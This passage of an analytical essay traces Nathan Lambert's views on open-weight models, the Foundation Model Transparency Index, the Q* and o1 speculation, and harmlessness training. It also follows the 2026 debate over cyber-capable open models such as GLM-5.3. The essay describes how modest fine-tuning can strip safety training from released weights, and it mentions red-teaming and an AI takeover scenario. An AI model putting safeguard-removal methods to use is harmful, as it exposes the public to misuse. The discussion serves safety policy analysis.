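Lambert wrote that companies would keep their data secret because publishing it increases their legal risk and destroys their moat, or lasting advantage. That spring, people disagreed about whether these companies had a moat at all. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published on 4 May, reproduced a leaked memo in which a Google researcher argued that open developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad said that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

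Lambert replied on 17 May in *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*. He agreed that a model is not a moat, as he had argued in December 2022. He thought the lasting advantages were users' data and habits.

His argument about data rested on the prompts developers need for fine-tuning. His rule of thumb was that a chat model needed at least 10,000 written answers and 100,000 comparisons, all closely matched to what users ask. Developers can rarely copy such prompts from the web. His team had examined conversations people had shared from ChatGPT and found only about half of the prompts useful, even on a generous reading. After filtering, open collections of this kind barely reached 100,000 examples. Lambert guessed that OpenAI and Google might each receive that many prompts every day. This was probably far too low, given how many people used ChatGPT, but a higher figure strengthens his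 case. The companies could also see how people behaved after each answer, and learn from this which users wrote the best prompts.

On habits, he relied on the rule that a new product must be about ten times better before ordinary users will switch. He thought most people would stay with Google even if Bing were twice as good. He then answered the memo point by point:

| The memo's claim | Lambert's reply |
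|---|---|
| People can run language models on a phone | Google could ship its own model with Android |
| Anyone can personalise a model on a laptop in an evening | Google has far more personal data to work with |
| Google has no secret sauce | Few digital companies do, but small differences matter at scale |
| People will not pay for a restricted model if a free one is as good | ChatGPT and Google's Bard were already free |
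| Google needs open developers more than they need Google | Most of the new open models learned from the outputs of ChatGPT or GPT-4 |

Lambert accepted the memo's technical points about cheap fine-tuning and the value of small, carefully chosen datasets, but complained that its writer understood machine learning better than business.

On the business question, Lambert has been right so far. Open models have come within months of the frontier without taking the market, and in November 2026 he wrote that closed companies such as Anthropic looked like some of the greatest businesses ever assembled. But he now explains their position mainly by talent, chips and economies of scale. The data advantage seems easier to get around, partly because open developers can train on a closed model's outputs, a practice he cited in arguing against the memo. This makes them dependent on the closed model, but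 it also gives them some of the benefit of its expensive data. OpenAI and Anthropic published posts in the autumn of 2026 on how to stop the practice.

### The dispute over the Transparency Index

A company can keep its model's weights private and still disclose much about how it made the model. In October 2023, a team led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models tried to measure such disclosure with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 32 indicators covered the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its distribution and use. The average score was 37, and Meta scored highest with 54 for Llama 2.

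Lambert criticized the index on 26 October in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), which he wrote with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. A revised version is on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. The index had scored BLOOM-Z, an open model from an international research project, and the four writers disclosed that each of them had worked on the project or belonged to an institution that took part.

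The critics argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Many indicators covered topics such as how a company bans users or what share of its customers work in each industry. A research group that puts weights online would have to spy on its users to learn their industries. Other indicators rewarded writing about possible harms. The critics replied that a gun seller does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries. GPT-4 received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it made the model.

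The critics also found errors in the index. It marked BLOOM-Z down for a lack of disclosure about who owned the computers used to train it, although the model's paper included that information. The index gave BLOOM-Z a score of 53, while the critics gave it 87, which they later lowered to 85.

The index's creators replied that a developer who releases weights can earn points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. They conceded that the first version of their critique had overlooked the remaining one, a point for full access to the model. By their revised count, releasing both the weights and the training data was worth only three points in 100. This is their strongest objection, and it follows from the index counting every indicator equally, which its creators confirmed to a reader on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

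Solaiman's distinction explains much of the disagreement. The critics cared most about replication, and Lambert defined transparency as "openness in good faith". Someone who wants to hold a company to account may care more about its treatment of data workers or its rules for users, and downloading the weights reveals neither. The index could reasonably count these as transparency. Combining them with replication in a single score was harder to defend, because the total doesn't show which kind of transparency a developer has provided.

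The critics also predicted that companies would raise their scores by hiring people to write documents. Later results partly support this prediction. In 2024 the index began asking companies to submit reports, and the average score rose to 58. Some of the new information was substantial, such as how much computing power companies used in training. But in the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues acknowledged that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in, and companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher.

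The average score across thirteen companies fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the new criteria, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. Companies were among their most secretive about training data and computing power, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

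Open developers' scores now vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. So people can download most of the best-known open-weight models of 2025 but learn little about how the developers made them, which was Lambert's complaint about Llama 2 in 2023.

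### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Two days later, while Altman was negotiating his return, Lambert published *OpenAI’s shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us*. He thought OpenAI had largely controlled how governments and the public imagined the future of AI, and few people had offered policymakers an alternative. He thought the crisis gave supporters of openness time to make a positive case, and admitted that they, himself included, had mostly been fighting back. He warned them not to present openness as a cure for incompetence, since open projects suffer from it too. He also expected an exodus of staff to slow OpenAI down and ease the race between companies. Altman returned within days, so supporters of openness had less time than Lambert had hoped.

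That same week, Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees saw a possible breakthrough in a project called Q\*, which could solve certain grade-school maths problems. OpenAI declined to comment. Lambert (2023) proposed what the project might be in *The Q\* hypothesis*, relying on little more than its name. In reinforcement learning, Q stands for the expected value of an action, and A\* is a well-known graph-search algorithm. Lambert therefore looked for a way to search through language, and he found the components of one in published papers.

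Lambert guessed that Q* combined tree-of-thoughts prompting with a process reward model. In tree-of-thoughts prompting, a model proposes several possible next steps in its reasoning and branches out from them. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished answer. OpenAI had published work on process reward models that year. Under Lambert's hypothesis, OpenAI generated trees of reasoning, used AI to score every step, and then trained the language model on the scored steps with offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored data instead of generating new answers during training. The scoring would explain the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters report. He was confident that the pieces fitted together but allowed that Q* might be something else.

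In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Lambert at first extended his earlier guess to explain it, proposing that OpenAI used process rewards during training and that the model ran a shallow search over possible steps while answering. On 4 December he retracted most of this in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He now thought that o1 wrote one long chain of reasoning, with no tree or search while answering, and that OpenAI could have produced this behaviour through very large-scale reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. He still saw a smaller role for feedback on individual steps, which might help create early examples or correct a chain that had ended in a wrong answer.

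The new account was also an inference from outside, but better evidence came in January 2025, when DeepSeek published the recipe for R1. Lambert praised R1 as a true replication of o1. DeepSeek had relied mainly on rewards for correct answers, and it reported that its attempts to use process reward models and tree search had not worked well. R1 shows that a developer can build such a model without the methods Lambert had imagined, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

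His 2023 guess was right that OpenAI was applying reinforcement learning to step-by-step reasoning, but wrong about the mechanism. Lambert partly blamed OpenAI because he thought its publicity for o1 had encouraged people to believe that it used search. One reader disagreed in the comments on his December post. The reader had taken OpenAI at its word and concluded that o1 did not use search, because OpenAI had called it a model and not a system, and each example it published showed a single line of reasoning. Lambert had also tried to take OpenAI at its word, but had concluded that o1 did use search.

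## Alignment, harmlessness and the release of model weights

Lambert was much less sure of himself on AI safety than on training methods or business. He opened *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*, from early 2023, by admitting that he had read little about how specialists define alignment. He tended not to read the forums where they published, and he invited them to correct him. He knew the subject mainly through reinforcement learning, where people had discussed it for years. When he was interviewing for jobs in 2022, established researchers from other fields asked him "what's up with this alignment thing", and he had no good answer.

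He gave deliberately broad definitions of three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was any system powerful enough to replace people at a task. Alignment was the problem of capturing human values, however messy, in advanced computer systems. Safety was research that aims to reduce existential risk, the risk that future AI destroys humanity or its prospects. A pocket calculator would meet his definition of AGI, and later in the post he switched to one based on market power. He would call a system AGI if it could make a company worth, say, ten times as much as Apple. This reflected his main worry, that the market would become far more concentrated than it already was.

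Lambert thought the public debate used careless language and the groups involved had no contact with each other. Journalists linked each new chatbot to AGI without asking what harm it might do. People called the competition between Google and Microsoft an arms race, a term he wanted to keep for relations between countries. On Twitter, people won approval by mocking alignment. He hoped RLHF would bring alignment researchers together with those who study fairness and bias, because it trains models directly on people's preferences and so makes the choice of values a practical problem for both groups.

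Lambert declined to discuss existential risk until the debate improved. He wrote that if people could not deal with today's problems, they had no chance with those ten or more years away. This argument supports working on today's problems, but it is a weak reason to put off the later ones, which may need different research and take a long time to solve.

The literature Lambert had skipped included a narrower definition. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, described an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Jessica Dai quoted this definition of "intent alignment" in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a critical 2023 essay in The Gradient. She objected that some people want bad things, and that a society rarely agrees on what it wants. She also thought that preference training taught chatbots to sound good without changing much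 underneath. Two answers she got from chatbots illustrate this point, though they prove little. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they named the students "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen" and made both shy and studious.

Dai's objection about bad intentions is the important one for open-weight models. A model that competently helps a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. To prevent it from helping, developers have to train the model to refuse some of its user's requests, which is part of what Anthropic calls harmlessness.

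### The harmlessness gap

In June 2023 Lambert, a supporter of open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* that these models were quickly becoming more capable but hardly anyone was working on making them safe. Developers tracked their progress on public leaderboards that measured only helpfulness. Hardware was also becoming less of a barrier. At the start of the year many consumer graphics cards could handle only the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, but Lambert thought the same cards might be able to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight version by 2024. Some developers released models with a warning about harmful output, but he expected businesses to use them anyway once they were good enough.

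Lambert's main remedy was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or unexpected output. Private companies did almost all of it at the time. Some testers looked for dangerous capabilities and others for bigoted or hurtful answers, which he considered the more urgent problem for open models. He wanted the open community to take part and to publish the results as scorecards, with a separate result for each kind of harm. He hoped developers could agree on a list of harms and all eventually pass, whereas a ranking encourages them to keep trying to overtake one another.

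As a first step, Lambert wanted the popular leaderboards to add a test of bias, fairness or alignment. He also thought Hugging Face, his employer, should offer RLHF as a service so that people could make a model safer before uploading it. He did not know who would pay for any of this.

Open developers could in principle copy Anthropic's published method, which trained a model to be helpful first and then harmless. Lambert thought this order suited a single, focused company better than a loose community, where one group might train a model to be helpful and nobody might then train it to be harmless. Harmlessness training can also make a model slightly worse at other things, an effect known as the alignment tax, and a business that chose its model from a leaderboard might not know about it.

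The second half of Anthropic's method was Constitutional AI. As Lambert described it, developers start with a model that follows instructions, train a reward model for helpfulness, and use RLHF to produce a helpful chat model. Then an AI model, instead of a person, judges a model's answers, and developers use its judgments to train a second reward model that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another round of reinforcement learning against this second reward model produces the final chat model.

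Lambert did not explain how the AI judge chooses between answers. It follows a set of written principles called the "constitution". Dai quoted one for judging which answer shows goals aligned with humanity's wellbeing, and complained that principles like this reward the appearance of good intentions.

Lambert thought Anthropic had designed Constitutional AI largely to reduce the burden of red-teaming on people. Every candidate model needs a new round of tests, and low-paid workers have to read the results. He called this a form of "ethics washing". Constitutional AI replaces some of that work with computation, though Anthropic had not said clearly how much. Open developers had reached only the starting point, a model that follows instructions. Many were also deleting evasive answers from their training data and calling the results "uncensored". This made the models more helpful, as Anthropic's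 order of steps requires, but Lambert doubted that it was in the spirit of Anthropic's work.

Readers disagreed in the comments about whether any of this could work. One, who had worked in fraud detection, wanted more red-teaming so people could prepare for new threats, but agreed that nobody could easily stop harmful open models from spreading. Another thought it was already too late to control them. He expected that if Hugging Face imposed safety requirements, developers who disliked them would host their models elsewhere, and criminals would build models to sell to scammers. He also asked what "harmless" meant, since he and Florida governor Ron DeSantis would agree on very little of it.

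The point about hosting is a strong objection to any plan that depends on everyone taking part, but a weaker one to scorecards, which can help a business choose a chatbot for its customers even if thousands of other models have no scores. The question of what "harmless" means is a bigger problem for scorecards, because Lambert's hope that everyone could pass relied on agreement about what to test.

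### The October argument

Four months later Lambert had largely given up on safety training as a condition for releasing a model. He made his case in Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers add most safety training after pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, and they use thousands of times less computing power for it.
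2. Researchers had just shown that modest further training can undo it, even in a model as quick to refuse as Llama 2's chat version.
3. A company is responsible for the models it deploys. Once somebody else alters and deploys a released model, responsibility passes to them.
4. Safety training in released weights therefore protects the developer from liability, but does not protect the public from malicious users.

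Lambert concluded that developers should still release their weights, and he no longer cared whether those weights had a safety filter. He expected Meta to keep including one, because it needed safe models for its own products and for the cloud companies that sold access to Llama. He thought OpenAI had the harder problem. Its customers could fine-tune its models, but OpenAI ran the altered versions on its own computers and so remained liable for them.

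The claim about computing power explains why safety training is fragile, but it describes how developers worked in 2023. Lambert allowed that this could change. He wrote that finding a way to build safety into pretraining without making the model less helpful would be about ten times more astonishing than another demonstration that safety training can be undone.

The claim about liability is less well supported, because Lambert cited no law or court case and was partly describing how responsibility ought to work. Even if he was right, liability only determines who pays after harm has happened, and it does little to deter an anonymous criminal.

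He also went too far in saying that filters protect only the developer. Many people use a released model without modifying it, and its safety training still protects them. In June, he had been most concerned about unprompted abuse from ordinary chatbots, which such training can reduce.

The largest gap in Lambert's argument is the step from the fragility of filters to the decision to release. If nobody can rely on a filter, a developer has to judge the model as though it had none. The developer can then release the model if it could do little damage unfiltered, but has a reason to keep the weights private if it could do a lot. Lambert's conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that the models of the time were not very dangerous.

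In a passage on attacks through prompts, Lambert wrote that nobody would have enough reason to build strong defences "until specific capabilities of models are known to be an actual risk". He also expected somebody to offer unfiltered models for a long time because the public wanted them, which would mean that any one release made little difference.

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that open-weight models potentially pose a higher risk than closed ones because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them, monitor their use or withdraw them after release. He therefore wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He and Lambert agree that filters can do little once the weights are public. But Lambert's default in 2023 was to keep releasing models until somebody demonstrated a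 danger, while Amodei wants developers to look for danger before a release because they cannot undo it.

Evidence about small models is also weak evidence about large ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing safeguards adds more danger in larger models than in smaller ones. Lambert could reasonably consider Llama 2 too weak to worry about, but his argument has to be made again for each more capable generation.

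### A specific capability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Commentators began to ask what would happen when an open-weight model had the same capabilities.

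Lambert replied that week in the Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalled similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both of which had passed, but he took this one more seriously because the weaknesses in computer systems were real and present. He accepted that cyberattacks might be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights became "morally grey". He also acknowledged that open-weight image generators had already crossed a separate line, since people were using them to make deepfakes of others without their consent.

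He still thought it was too soon to hold back open models in general. He roughly estimated that running a model the size of Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips, costing around $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. He also argued that open developers would take 6 to 18 months to catch up, a delay he called a blessing because it gave defenders time to prepare.

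The delay turned out to be short and shrinking. In July AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. In August the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, 2026). After the release, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself and that its safeguards were weak. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government assessment had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

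This seems to satisfy the condition Lambert set in 2023, because anyone could now download weights with a specific dangerous capability. In early October, however, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but only as a faster version of an existing trend. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. In 2023 he had asked whether anyone knew of a dangerous capability, but now he was asking whether it had caused visible damage, which is harder for critics to show. A month was also a short time for such evidence to appear.

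Within weeks, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures led people to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but wrote "I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and that some safety researchers had described the risk reasonably. He also noted that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit a hostile website.

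The disclosures do not show who was right. Defenders look for flaws too, and both sides can use closed models to find them. A count of successful attacks that relied on open-weight models would be better evidence.

### Positions in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and supporters of openness organized in opposition. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind a letter of 24 July, among them Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Microsoft (2026), which led the effort, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models are not inherently safe. Outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

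Amodei agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but he did not accept that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He was most worried about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but defending a population could take years. That difference is a good reason not to generalize from software, where defenders can use the same model to find a flaw and distribute a fix over the internet.

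Lambert himself believes that openness makes AI safer by letting more people study it. In his Harvard lecture in October, he placed himself among those who support open models for the sake of science, rather than for profit or out of a belief in freedom. He had made a broader case in June with Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) conceded that governments should monitor open models near the frontier, but applied to AI the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line. A correction also reaches only those who install the update, and a malicious user can keep the old version.

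His practical objection to a ban is stronger. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) argued that if America banned a model and China did not, criminals would still download it while law-abiding Americans went without. He thought that only a global agreement could limit open models, and that the world was not close to one. He also accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect its business, and pointed out that outsiders had gained access to Mythos even during its restricted trial. Amodei replied two weeks later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that a ban would do nothing to stop criminals. He agreed that testing would have to be global to be effective, but was more hopeful that China would cooperate, at least on biological weapons. They therefore disagree less about bans than the accusations suggest, but they still differ on whether governments should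 require tests before release and how likely an international agreement is.

Some developers of open-weight models now accept much of Amodei's reasoning about release. The American company Thinking Machines wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July, that it could not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard. It therefore tested altered versions of its Inkling models as well as the originals, and had outside groups look for dangerous capabilities. They found none that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. That comparison is sensible for a single release, but each more capable model raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk could pass. Thinking Machines also wants research on separating dangerous capabilities from general ones, and Anthropic has worked with the research company AE Studio on a related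 approach. If this succeeds, the safety of released weights would no longer depend on a thin layer of later training, the weakness Lambert described in 2023.

Scott Alexander, a writer close to the AI safety movement, prefers to wait before seeking a ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August, he predicted that open weights would probably prove unsustainable but saw no need to put political effort into banning them yet. Criminal hacking is visible, so he expects governments to act after the first serious damage and well before a collapse. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which might give no warning. He also admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a very large one. Amodei's point about withdrawal is another argument against waiting, because a government that bans a model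 after an attack cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.
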